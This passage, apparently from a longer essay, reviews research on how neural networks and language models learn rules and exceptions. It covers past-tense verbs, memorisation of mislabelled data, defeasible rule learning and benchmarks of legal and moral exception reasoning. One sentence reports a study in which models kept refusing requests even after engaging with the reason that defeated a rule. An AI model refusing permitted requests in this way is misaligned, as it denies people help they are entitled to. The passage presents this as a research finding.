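Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", and fewer than 200 are irregular. In 1986, the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a neural network to turn a verb's stem into its past tense. The same weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) handled both "walk" and "go", and nobody gave the network a rule or a list of exceptions. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that people use a general rule to add "-ed" and a separate memory to supply irregular forms such as "went".

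Pinker and Prince also showed that the network performed badly. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) reports Pinker and Prince's estimate that the network ranked the correct past tense first for only about 67% of verbs. It turned "ping" into "pang" and "eat" into "ated", whereas children more often extend the rule too far and say "comed". The network performed badly partly because it received each word as an unordered set of three-sound sequences, so it couldn't distinguish "algal" (straight) from "algalgal" (ramrod straight) in the Australian language Oykangand.

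Kirov and Cotterell repeated the task with a network design from machine translation that reads a word one sound at a time and then produces another word. They used 4,039 verbs, of which 168 were irregular, and held some back for testing. On the training verbs, the network got 99.9% of the regular forms and 97.6% of the irregular forms right. On the test verbs, it got 98.9% of the regular forms right but only 28.6% of the irregular ones. For comparison, they ran a program that learns explicit rules, which got all the regular test verbs right but none of the irregular verbs, even those it had trained on.

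When the network got a new irregular verb wrong, it always extended the rule, as in "throwed". Three of the five verbs it got right, "retold", "partook" and "withdrew", contain irregular verbs from the training data. Of the other two, "slung" resembles "flung" and "clung", and "forsook" resembles "took". Many irregular verbs are therefore only partly arbitrary, since someone who knows "clung" has a reasonable chance of guessing "slung".

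This showed that one network can produce both regular and irregular forms, but not how it does so. Kirov and Cotterell write that they cannot tell whether their network contains one route or two, because its internal computations are opaque. They also point out that looking up an irregular form can be described as applying a rule that covers a single verb, which makes the two theories harder to tell apart than participants in the debate assumed.

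Critics also worried that a network that merely extends the most common pattern would seem to have learned a default, because in English "-ed" is both. Ma and Gao (2022), in *How do we get there?*, describe a 2020 study by McCurdy and colleagues in which networks gave invented German nouns the most frequent plural too often and did not match German speakers.

Ma and Gao trained transformers, the design behind today's language models, on different mixtures of English verbs. When 4% of the training verbs were irregular, their basic model got 97% of new regular verbs and 2% of new irregular verbs right. With equal numbers of each, it got 73% and 23% right, and when 73% of the verbs were irregular, it got 59% and 32% right. How widely the network applied the rule thus depended on how common the exceptions were, although it also had fewer regular verbs to learn from in each pass through the data.

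The rules people learn may have a similar limit. The linguist Charles Yang has proposed that a rule covering N words stops applying to new words once it has more than N/ln N exceptions. For Kirov and Cotterell's 4,039 verbs, the limit would be about 486 exceptions, far more than the 168 in their data.

Ma and Gao also found that accuracy on regular verbs depended mainly on how many different verbs were in the training data, while accuracy on irregular verbs depended more on how often each one appeared. That makes sense if variety helps a network find a rule and repetition helps it memorise. Ma and Gao infer that the models had some abstract representation of regularity. But these results are about learning, and a network could learn regular and irregular verbs differently without storing them separately. The models' answers on invented verbs also matched people's answers only weakly.

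### The Rules-and-Facts model

English has a fixed stock of irregular verbs, and nobody can calculate in advance how well a network ought to learn them. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, designed an artificial problem that avoids both difficulties. Each example is a list x of d random numbers, and its label is +1 or −1. A hidden list of numbers, w⋆, defines the rule. With probability 1 − ε, the label follows it:

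y = sign(w⋆ · x / √d)

Here w⋆ · x is the sum of the entry-by-entry products. With probability ε, a coin toss decides the label instead, and the example counts as a "fact". The learner receives n labeled examples, but no information about which are facts. A coin toss agrees with the rule half the time, so if 10% of the examples are facts, only about 5% of the labels break the rule.

Farné and colleagues measure two kinds of error. The generalisation error is the share of new examples on which the learner's answer differs from the rule. The memorisation error is the share of facts in the training data on which its answer differs from the label. A learner that guesses scores 50% on both. In the training data, the facts look exactly like labelling mistakes, which statisticians would normally want a learner to ignore. A few cases of permissible cutting among hundreds of assaults could also look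 like mistakes.

A linear model has a single list of weights w and answers with the sign of w · x. Its generalisation error is the angle between w and w⋆, divided by 180 degrees. If w points in the same direction as w⋆, the model applies the rule perfectly but gets half of the facts wrong, because their labels are coin tosses unrelated to w⋆. To get more facts right, it has to turn w away from w⋆, and every degree it turns adds errors on new examples. Researchers control this trade-off with a penalty on large weights, and a weak penalty lets the model fit more facts.

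The second type of learner, kernel regression, compares a new example with every training example and adds up the results:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ K(ρᵢ), where ρᵢ = x · xᵢ / d

The number ρᵢ measures the overlap between the new example and training example i. It is close to 0 for unrelated examples and about 1 for identical ones. The function K, called the kernel, turns overlap into similarity, and training sets the weights wᵢ. Many such kernels describe an extremely wide network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so only the output layer learns.

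When d is large, the results depend on only two properties of the kernel:

μ₁² = K′(0) and μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

Any kernel with these values performs like K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ², where ρ is the overlap between two examples. If d is 10,000, two different examples have an overlap of roughly 0.01, and its square is 0.0001. An example's overlap with itself is 1, and so is the square. The squared term is therefore large only when a training example comes up again, so it can store that example's label while hardly affecting any other answer. The ρ term is small for any pair of different examples, but over thousands of examples the small contributions add up to the rule.

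The network's score for a fact is the sum of the rule's contribution and a correction specific to that fact, which can be large enough to reverse the answer. The network thus combines a general rule with a memory of individual cases. This resembles an override in that the rule still contributes to the score even when the correction reverses the answer. But no signal blocks the rule, and each correction works for only one fact.

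The ratio μ₁/μ⋆ determines how the kernel divides its capacity. If the ratio is too high, the learner needs a penalty to learn the rule as well as it can, and the penalty makes it forget some facts. If the ratio is too low, it recalls every fact but learns a worse rule. For training that minimises squared error, Farné and colleagues derived the best value:

μ₁/μ⋆ = 1 / √(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

This is about 1.03 when 10% of the examples are facts, 0.83 when 20% are, and 0.44 when half are. As the share of facts grows, more capacity should go to memory.

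One worked example has 10% facts and about 2.2 training examples per dimension. Even an ideal learner that knew how the data arose would have a generalisation error of 20.08%. With squared-error training and the best penalty for each, the linear model and two standard kernels all reached 20.84%, so they applied the rule equally well, but they differed on the facts. No penalty gave the linear model reasonably low error on both the rule and the facts. A kernel based on the "erf" function, with a ratio of about 3.3, also failed to do well on both because it has so little capacity to memorise. A kernel based on ReLU, a function common in modern networks, has a ratio of about 1.7 and could recall nearly all the facts while still applying the rule well. At the ideal ratio of 1.03, a kernel recalls every fact and still has a generalisation error of 20.84%, so memorising the exceptions does not make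 it worse at applying the rule.

The kernel method trained with squared error still needs more data than the ideal learner. Its generalisation error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples, whereas the ideal learner's shrinks in proportion to 1/n. To halve its error, the kernel method therefore needs four times as many examples, and the ideal learner only twice as many. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match the ideal rate while also memorising the facts.

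They then tried a version with photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. The rule was that cats were labeled +1 and dogs −1. Cars, which made up 20% of the training images, were each given a random label. Kernel methods showed the same kind of trade-off as in the theory, and the setting that learned the rule best was not the best one for recalling the cars' labels.

A kernel has fixed features, whereas a real network learns its own. One experiment tested whether this matters by training networks on 6,144 images of cats, dogs and cars, including 1,228 cars, then refitting only the last layer with many different penalties. With random features, the last layer that did best on new cats and dogs mislabelled a substantial share of the cars. With the features of a trained two-layer network, the best last layer did better on the animals and mislabelled fewer cars. With those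 of a trained four-layer network, it labelled every car correctly. Ordinary training can therefore produce features that let the last layer fit both the rule and the exceptions. The experiment doesn't show how training does this, or that the extra layers are the reason.

Nothing in the theory marks an example as a fact, but a network trained on the photographs can recognise a car and could learn to treat cars separately. This matters for moral exceptions because a network can also recognise surgery. Recognising a willing patient helps it predict that the surgeon may cut her, although recognising a new car doesn't help it predict the car's label.

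### Where networks keep memorised examples

The four-layer network had the rule and the facts available in the same features, but this doesn't show whether separate parts of the network stored them. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on data with 10% wrong labels and looked for such parts. To change a network's answer on a mislabelled image, they had to switch off about 5 neurons on average, compared with about 16 for a correctly labelled one. These neurons were scattered over many layers. When they reset a single layer and retrained it on correct labels only, the network usually still gave the wrong labels it had memorised, so the other layers must have held enough information to produce them.

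They then designed a network to store its memories in chosen neurons. Some neurons stayed active for every image. Each image also had a few extra neurons that were active only when that image came up in training. After training, they switched off all the extra neurons.

| Accuracy before and after switching off the extra neurons | Mislabelled training images | Correctly labelled training images | New images |
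|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

For the mislabelled images, "accuracy" means agreement with the wrong label. Random guessing among the ten classes would match that label about 10% of the time, so 3.1% suggests that, once the exception was gone, the network followed the rule again and assigned most of these images to their true class.

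The network also lost photographs whose labels were supposed to be correct, which is more worrying. Most were ambiguous, unusual or, on inspection, mislabelled in the original collection. The network had put rare but correct cases in the same store as errors. If a network's training data included only a few emergency operations, it might also memorise them individually, and removing its memorised errors could then remove a justified exception too. Maini and colleagues forced the network to use a separate store, so their result shows that such a store is possible, but not that networks normally build one.

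Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, studied small transformers that were not forced to separate a rule from its exceptions. They trained one network on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. Early in training, the network answered even these sums correctly, although its training data never contained their correct answers. It switched to the wrong answers only later.

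After the switch, the researchers applied the network's final output step to its earlier layers to read off the first digit of the answer at each one. At layer 2, this gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised digit about 10%. At layer 3, it almost always gave the memorised digit. The network was still computing the sum and then replacing the answer at the end.

Du and colleagues conclude that memorisation builds on the network's reasoning and does not override it. The general answer is still present when the network gives the exception, as it would be if the exception overrode the rule, but they did not find a separate mechanism for the exceptions. In the sums, the memorised answers came from slight shifts in neurons that the network already used for addition. In another task, a network answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with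 some wrong answers to memorise. A network has to identify the mentor to work out the true answer, but it could recall a memorised answer without doing so. Yet when the researchers removed the information about the mentor from the activations, the network became worse at recalling the memorised answers too.

Studies of larger language models have reported a cleaner separation. *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports distinct neurons for memorisation and generalisation in GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, after training that included fixed input-output pairs to memorise. It also notes that its definition of generalisation is less complete than its definition of memorisation. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) sorts combinations of weights by curvature, which is how sharply a model's error bends upwards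 when the weights move in a given direction. This separates memorisation from generalisation in language and vision models. However, different tasks draw on different parts of the curvature range, and the paper places them on a continuum between reciting a passage and reasoning from scratch.

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) finds one direction in a model's activations that controls the balance between reasoning and memorisation. It defines memorisation as poor reasoning on questions unlike those in the training data. A model can have that weakness without storing any exceptions, so the direction is not a switch between a rule and its exceptions.

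### Exceptions with a rule of their own

Nearly all of these experiments used random or wrong labels, which are arbitrary exceptions. The 1,228 car labels came from 1,228 coin tosses, and there is no shorter way to record them than to list every result. The exception for surgery can be stated in one sentence, "Cutting a consenting patient is not wrong", however many operations it covers. A network that finds this second rule no longer needs to store each operation separately.

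We could not tell from the two scores in the Rules-and-Facts model whether a network had learned about consent or had stored every operation separately. The memorisation error counts only exceptions from the training data, so both networks would score zero on it. We would also need to measure the error on new exceptions. The model has no such measure because it sets the answer for each exception by coin toss, so a new exception has no right answer to predict. Farné and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that exceptions may refine a rule, a possibility their model leaves out.

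In 1994, the psychologists Robert Nosofsky, Thomas Palmeri and Stephen McKinley proposed that people learn a category with a few exceptions by looking for a simple rule and separately remembering the items that break it. Later work suggests that the separation is incomplete. *A Mathematical Theory of Relational Generalization in the Face of Exceptions* (Cheng and Lippl, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Xie and Mack in which models of human learning kept exceptions distinct from ordinary items but also connected them through shared characteristics. Such a learner would distinguish surgery from assault but still represent both as cutting.

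Cheng and Lippl analysed a simple network on a task with one exception. The network learns that A beats B, B beats C, and so on down to G, along with one result that breaks the order, for example that E beats C. It then has to answer new questions, such as whether A beats D. A network that only compares the letters' ranks can't learn the exception, because C ranks above D and D ranks above E, so C must rank above E. To store the exception, the network has to represent E and C as a pair.

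But a network that represents every pair as a separate item can't use the pairs it has learned to infer that A beats D. Cheng and Lippl measure the balance between representing letters and representing pairs on a scale from 0 (only single letters) to 1 (only whole pairs). With seven letters and an exception for C and E, the network answered the new questions correctly only if this number was above 0 and below 0.3. The kernels in the Rules-and-Facts model needed a similar balance between a part shared across examples and a part specific to each one.

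The exception also made the network's correct answers about the rest of the order less decisive, because it added a second ranking that conflicted with the original. A similar effect might contribute to the spread of narrow exceptions during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The analysis covers a network with a fixed hidden layer, and its predictions for people still need testing. The exception was also arbitrary, so there was no second rule for the network to find.

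### When learned rules form a defeasible theory

Finding a second rule isn't enough, because the learner also has to get its relation to the first rule right. In 2026, Madzime and Meyer, in *Toward Defeasible Machine Learning*, proved a condition under which a set of learned if-then rules really does work as a system of defaults and exceptions. The running example satisfies it if we write it as follows:

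- Cut → wronged
- Cut and said yes → not wronged
- Cut, said yes and threatened → wronged

When several rules apply to a case, the most specific one decides. Under a condition called strict global exception closure, if two rules could apply to the same case and give opposite verdicts, one must contain all the other's conditions and at least one more. If we shortened the rule about consent to "said yes → not wronged", it would conflict with "cut → wronged", and neither rule would contain all the other's conditions, as in the Nixon diamond.

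Madzime and Meyer proved that a rule set that meets the condition gives the same conclusion on every fully described case as three standard systems of defeasible logic. They first remove any rule that never decides a case. The three systems often give different conclusions, so the match comes from the structure of the rules rather than a convenient choice of logic.

The proof ranks cases by how exceptional they are. To find the ranks in the running example, we temporarily treat all three rules as having no exceptions. A cut alone causes no contradiction, so it has rank 0. If the patient said "yes" to the cut, the rules imply that the patient was both wronged and not wronged. Setting aside the rule for cutting alone removes the contradiction, so this case has rank 1. If there was also a threat, the remaining two rules still contradict each other, so we also set aside the rule about consent,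 and the case has rank 2. Each case's rank equals its number of layers of exceptions, and the highest-ranked rule that applies gives the verdict.

Madzime and Meyer learned such rules from decision trees, which classify a case by asking yes-or-no questions in sequence. Suppose that most cuttings in a dataset are wrong, most with a "yes" are not wrong, and most with both a "yes" and a threat are wrong. Their method adds a rule wherever the majority verdict changes, which gives the three rules above. It also adds one at the end of each branch. The condition always holds for these rules, because rules on the same branch are nested and rules on different branches can't apply to the same case.

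The method was about as accurate as a small neural network on three standard datasets. It scored 94.6% on breast tumours with 13 rules (the network scored 94.0%), 99.9% on poisonous and edible mushrooms with 14 rules (almost 100%), and 89.7% on a bank's marketing records with 38 rules (90.0%). On the bank data, though, the rules missed more customers in the smaller class than the network did.

Because the method takes its defaults from majorities, it can learn the wrong ones. In hospital records, most people who are cut have agreed to it. A tree trained on those records would start with "cut → not wronged" and treat refusal as the exception. It could still classify every fully described case correctly. But if a description didn't mention consent, the tree would classify the cut as permissible, which reverses the ordinary default.

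The same tree can also produce rules without exceptions. If we write down only the rules at the ends of its branches, each lists all its conditions, no rule overrides another, and every verdict on a fully described case stays the same. As with Schauer's rewritten laws, the two versions can differ only when facts are missing, and the proof doesn't cover those cases. Madzime and Meyer note that the three logics handle missing information differently and that their classifier doesn't generally match any of them.

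Their rules also go from the facts of a case to a verdict without an intermediate conclusion such as "her consent was valid". The exception for threats is therefore specific to cutting, like the top-ranked rule in Horty's system, and ten kinds of act would need 30 rules. With an intermediate concept of valid consent, 12 would be enough: one default for each act, one rule for when consent is valid, and one for what valid consent permits. If the learner then found out that lies also invalidate consent, it would have to add ten rules to the longer list but change only one in the shorter.

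## Tests of reasoning when the exception is stated

Madzime and Meyer's method had to find its rules in data. Many tests of language models instead state both the rule and its exception in the question. But in MoralExceptQA and a study of policy exceptions, the model has to find the exception itself. Even when both are stated, a model can go wrong in two ways. For example, the rule might be "Nobody may cut a patient unless she agrees, except where someone has threatened her." A model may misread this by attaching the last clause to the ban on cutting instead of to her agreement, and so conclude that a threat makes the operation permissible. Another model may read the rule correctly and recognise that the threat matters, but still approve of the operation because she said yes, even though the threat should override her agreement.

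### Birds, penguins and owls

The simplest tests use generics, which are statements about a kind without a word such as "all" or "most". "Birds fly" is a generic, and people still accept it after someone reminds them about penguins. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, tested whether seven open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, would do the same. They tested each model only on generics it had already accepted. For "Birds fly", they showed the model its own "yes", added "Penguins don't fly" and asked again. One dataset had about 650 everyday generics. The other had 260 abstract pairs, such as "Birds have property P" and "Eagles do not have property P", where knowing about birds doesn't help.

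Once the prompt stated an exception, agreement with the generic fell significantly for every model on both datasets, and four models stopped accepting any of the abstract generics. Leidinger and colleagues say this is in line with human reasoning. That is odd, because by their own account people keep the generic, and only someone reasoning in classical logic would drop it. A model that gives up "birds fly" because of penguins is treating the exception as a counter-example.

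The control conditions make even that conclusion doubtful. In one, the added sentence supported the generic ("Owls fly"), and in another it was irrelevant ("Hoes can be used to cut grass"). Neither should lower agreement, but both did for every model. Mixtral's agreement with the abstract generics fell below 10% after a supporting example. Much of the drop in agreement may therefore have come from repeating the question, which a model could treat as a sign that its first answer was wrong. Only OpenHermes kept its agreement above 85% on both datasets when the added sentence was irrelevant. It accepted some abstract generics after any supporting or irrelevant sentence and rejected them after an exception, as it would if it interpreted "birds" as "all birds".

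### Reasoning from a generic to a case

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* asks what a model will conclude about an individual when it has been given the generic. The study covered 28 models and 20 patterns of inference, with yes-or-no questions. Three of the patterns show what it demanded:

- Birds fly, and Tweety is a bird. The model should conclude that Tweety flies.
- Birds fly, penguins don't, all penguins are birds, and Tweety is a penguin. The model should conclude that Tweety doesn't fly, because the more specific generic wins.
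- Heavy blocks are on the table. Blocks A and B are heavy, but A is not on the table. The model should still conclude that B is, because A's exception doesn't extend to B.

The researchers also wrote versions with invented words, such as "Zarpies live in the ocean". The models' answers to these correlated at 0.95 with their answers to the ordinary versions, so the answers depended little on facts about real animals. The table shows results for some of the models on 15 patterns that logicians agree about, where guessing would score 50%.

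| Model | Accuracy with the question alone | Change with worked examples (points) | Change with step-by-step reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 96.5% | −6.8 | −7.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.0% | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 93.5% | +2.0 | −12.6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 78.2% | +16.3 | +17.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 78.1% | −1.0 | −41.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 58.5% | +10.6 | −7.5 |

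Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 11 points among the models that had scored above 75%. The researchers read the wrong answers of three models to find out why. The mistakes in the explanations included treating the generic as a universal statement, requiring deductive proof, and rejecting a generic because it might not hold for an overwhelming majority.

The high scores are less impressive in light of a further experiment, in which the researchers changed "can we defeasibly infer" to "does it deductively follow". "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat" don't deductively imply that Chuck is cute, since he could be an exception. On this simplest pattern, the models were right 80.5% of the time about the default conclusion but only 25.1% of the time about the deductive one. Models that did better on one question tended to do worse on the other. A model could therefore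 have answered many of the default questions correctly by reading generics as exceptionless, or by favouring "yes". The penguin pattern is a better test, because "all birds fly" and "no penguins fly" contradict each other once Tweety is a penguin.

### Obligation and permission

Testing models on duties is more complicated than testing them on birds, because models have learned a good deal about what people ought to do. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested five models on the basic logic of obligation and permission, using problems that contained no exceptions. GPT-4o got 84% of the problems right from the instructions alone and 97% with a worked example of each pattern.

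Most models did poorly on the step from "you must" to "you may", although they usually accepted the logically equivalent step from "you may not" to "it is not the case that you must". The wording caused some of these failures. For example, GPT-4o rejected the inference from "people must look after their health" to "people can choose to look after their health", as many people would.

Without worked examples, GPT-4o scored 94% when the statements fitted common sense and 72% when they contradicted it, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". What a model learned about duties in training can thus interfere with how it applies a rule stated in the question. That learning can also help, which makes correct answers harder to interpret. A model might give the right verdict on the surgeon because its training text covered surgery, not because it applied the stated exception.

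### Attaching an exception to the right clause

Legal texts have many nested exceptions that few people know by heart. *From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced NormBench, a set of 2,290 provisions from Chinese law, US tax law, the EU's data protection regulation and company policies. Of these, 500 are official English translations of Chinese provisions also in the set. The model has to turn each provision into a tree with a branch for the general rule and a branch for each exception. It must link every part of the tree to exact words in the text and mark on the general branch which cases the exceptions remove. Six annotators with legal training checked and corrected the reference trees.

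The researchers scored the trees with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises missed items and wrongly added ones. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.42 to 0.45 for picking out the right pieces of text, but only 0.21 to 0.25 for linking those pieces correctly.

Models scored lower on links as exceptions became more nested. GPT-5.2 scored 0.22 on text without an exception, 0.18 with one exception, and 0.07 when the exception had its own exception. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 0.24 to 0.17 and then 0.13. Chen and colleagues found that models often produced a plausible hierarchy of exceptions but connected it to the wrong words. A model's output might correctly show that a law on surgery contains an exception to an exception, but attach the clause about threats to the ban. They call the practical result "silent scope omission", in which the model applies the general rule, drops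 a nested exception, and produces an answer that looks compliant.

The models' readings also varied with language. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well on the Chinese provisions and their English translations, but its two trees for the same provision often differed, averaging 0.38 on a scale where 1 means the same structure.

These low scores partly reflect how strict the task is. Two annotators working separately on the complex passages attached exceptions in exactly the same way only 66% of the time before discussing them. NormBench therefore gives good evidence that nesting makes attachment harder, but weaker evidence that models are far worse at it than trained readers.

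*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models apply rules to a case. Its 6,232 tasks cover US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law, and each includes the relevant rules and facts. The model either answers directly or writes a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, which a computer then runs.

The researchers tested eight general-purpose models on a smaller set of hard cases. OpenAI's o3 did best on calculating tax, at 44.4%, and GPT-5.1 did best on housing law, with an F1 of 46.8 out of 100. Guessing on the housing questions would score about 50 if "yes" and "no" were equally common. Some models scored below 20 when they answered directly, so the hard housing questions seem to include many that consistently mislead models. On baggage fees, o3 got 90.8% with worked examples of Prolog programs and 18.5% without them,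 so a low score can reflect trouble with the format.

Dou and colleagues then looked at hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed on every attempt. In housing law, over 93% of these failures came from using the wrong rule or subsection. In the tax calculations, models more often chose the right rule but recorded facts wrongly, such as a person's filing status. In the baggage cases, the errors were mostly arithmetic. The "wrong rule" category covers more than missed exceptions, and the samples are small. With only 35 hard tax calculations, the uncertainty range for o3's 44.4% is about 29% to 60%.

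### When the exception doesn't win

Chen and colleagues added a tree diagram of the statute to legal questions, which should help a great deal if misreading the clauses is the only problem. On cases where an exception decided the outcome, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 25.7% to 32.0%, but GPT-4o-mini dropped from 42.2% to 38.0%. The trees contained errors, so the experiment can't show how much of the problem was misreading.

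In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) come closer to separating the two failures. Their program generates conversations about made-up things with names like "Kitylu", so a model can't rely on prior knowledge of birds or surgery. The model is given some default rules and answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to a question about one individual. It then gets new facts one at a time and answers the same question again after each one. In part of the test, it also classifies each new fact as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or making no difference. The researchers ran the full set of 900 conversations and 18,390 questions on nine models.

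After GPT-5.1 had answered "yes", it was right about 97% of the time when a new fact supported that answer, but only 3.5% of the time when a new fact defeated it. GPT-5-mini correctly classified 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the correct new answer in only 20.3% of cases. For Llama 3.1 70B, the corresponding figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. Similarly, models in *Blind Refusal* often engaged with the reason that defeated a rule but still refused the request.

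Sadhu and colleagues interpret the pattern as confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and resist evidence against it. Some of their results fit this interpretation poorly. A model that changes its answer from "yes" to "unknown" when the correct answer is "no" is wrong, but it has not kept its original answer. Over whole conversations in which the correct answer changed, GPT-5-mini kept its original answer only 2% of the time.

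Recognising the defeater also depended on the order of the questions. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy in spotting weakening facts fell from 97.0% to 26.4% when the researchers asked about a fact's effect before asking for the answer. Performance varied with the kind of reasoning too, and GPT-5-mini handled supporting and defeating facts almost equally well when categories inherited properties from broader categories.

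For *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) wrote 225 scenarios about immigration, insurance and a fictional law on certifying spacecraft. A typical rule requires something unless an exemption applies, and it includes from the start a further condition that can cancel the exemption. The running example has the same structure. The three researchers work for Aethis, a company with a competing system for applying rules, so they had an interest in finding failures.

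In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. The researchers ran the seven it had missed ten more times each, and it was wrong all 70 times. In every error, the model rejected someone who qualified for an exemption, applying the general requirement when the exemption should have overridden it. The researchers then told the model to consider each exemption independently. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model also granted 20 exemptions that it should have refused, and its accuracy dropped to 65%. Other prompts might work, but this result shows that getting a model to grant more exemptions doesn't necessarily make its decisions more accurate.

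### Whether newer models do better

Recent models handle short chains of stated exceptions well. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong on only 1.5% of the spacecraft scenarios. GPT-5.4's accuracy on 58 insurance scenarios rose from 96.6% to 100%. Both models' results changed while their names stayed the same. Simpson and colleagues treat this as a problem in itself, because a company that tests a model one month can't assume the result will hold the next.

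It is less clear whether newer models do better on longer problems. NormBench and DeonticBench cover models only up to late 2025. In DeonticBench, GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5.1 on baggage fees (78% against 52%, using each model's best method) but did worse on tax (28% against 44%).

In *ArgGYM*, Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models on 1,440 formal problems in which arguments rebut and undercut one another. The tasks include finding what defeats a conclusion and adding a premise or rule that restores it. A model gets credit only if its whole answer is correct. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 45.0% of the problems overall, with 57.5% in the simplest third and 35.0% in the most complex third. Qwen3.8 27B scored 39.2%, and its predecessor of the same size, Qwen3.5 27B, scored 39.3%.

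Reasoning before answering now mostly helps, though it hurt many older models on generics. It raised Qwen3.5 27B's score on these problems from 31.5% to 39.3% and Gemma 4 31B's from 14.4% to 27.3%. In the conversations about made-up things, it shrank Qwen3-32B's gap between supporting and defeating facts from 67 points to less than one, but GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before it answers, still had a gap of 67 points. Reasoning may help more now because developers have since trained models to reason at length, whereas the 2025 study of generics only asked for reasoning in the prompt.

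Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on problems from the same generator, and its success rate on new problems rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. It also improved at levels of complexity that were left out of the training. At least some of the difficulty therefore comes from a lack of training on this kind of problem, not from a fixed limit of the models.

### What a correct answer shows

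A model can reach the right verdict without being able to explain which rule was overridden. *NormWorlds-CF* (Zhang, 2026) builds small artificial worlds with rules, exceptions and priorities. In one, apprentices may not enter an archive, people on an emergency rescue may, and the second rule takes priority. Alice is an apprentice on a rescue, so she may enter. A small model trained only on verdicts got every verdict right on new cases. But it fully explained the winning rule in only 10% of cases, and never fully explained why the opposite verdict failed. After training that included such explanations, it correctly explained why the opposite verdict failed in 95% of cases.

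The score of zero exaggerates the gap, because the verdict-only model had never practised writing these accounts and got some parts of them right. Still, its perfect verdicts would have led an observer to credit it with more understanding than it could demonstrate.

Even perfect accounts would show only that a model can use a stated exception, because the question supplies the rule, the exception and often their ranking. A model could correctly apply "Nobody may glorp a zarpie unless it has blicked" without any concept of glorping. If we replace the invented words with "cut", "patient" and "agreed", the same procedure gives the right verdict on the surgeon, whether or not the model has a concept of consent that it would use unprompted.

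To find out whether a model has learned an exception, researchers have to leave it out of the question and see whether the model supplies it. Failing a test that states the exception is also weak evidence that the model hasn't learned it. GPT-5.1, for example, seldom revised its conclusions about Kitylus, but it may have learned from thousands of stories and court reports that a frightened patient's "yes" doesn't count.

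## Tests of whether models make the exceptions people make

When researchers don't state the exception in the question, they can't grade the model's answer against it, so most compare the answer with ordinary people's judgments of the same case.

### Queues, murals and cannonballs

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) introduced MoralExceptQA, an early test of this kind. It has 148 short cases about three rules: don't jump a queue, don't interfere with other people's property, and don't cannonball into the pool at a summer camp. The researchers invented the pool rule, and each case about it gives the reason for the rule, which is either that the splashing ruins the art children are making beside the pool or that the noise distracts them.

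The cases differ in whether breaking the rule would defeat its purpose, in who would gain and in who would lose. Among the Americans who judged them, 88% said a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar could order without waiting, but only 5% said a passenger whose flight leaves in three hours could skip the line. In the property cases, a stranger asks a man called Hank to damage his neighbour's property. Only 3% of people thought Hank could break all the neighbour's windows for $100, while 87% thought he could paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter if the stranger would otherwise kill Hank's son.

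The pool cases include both undercutting and rebutting defeaters. The rule against noisy jumps serves no purpose if there is no art class that day, so the absence of a class undercuts the rule. If a bee is attacking a child, the noise would still disturb the class, but the child has a strong reason to jump. That reason is a rebutting defeater, and 70% of people accepted this exception.

People tended to allow the act in 39% of the cases, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 61% of the time. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was right 64% of the time, and nearly all its mistakes were failures to make an exception. Two smaller models, RoBERTa-large and ALBERT, instead allowed almost everything.

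Jin and colleagues then asked InstructGPT about the rule's purpose and who would gain or lose before it gave a verdict. This raised its F1 score from 53.9 to 64.5 out of 100 (guessing scored 49.4), but its accuracy rose by less than two points. The model made more exceptions with the extra questions, but many of the new ones were wrong.

The error analysis suggests why. InstructGPT was clearly better than chance at judging how much harm an act would do, but close to chance at judging whether the act went against the rule's purpose. Of its explanations, 79% quoted the rule without mentioning the special circumstances. It even answered that cannonballs were banned on days without an art class, although the question gave the class as the reason for the ban.

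### The torn shirt and the extra cent

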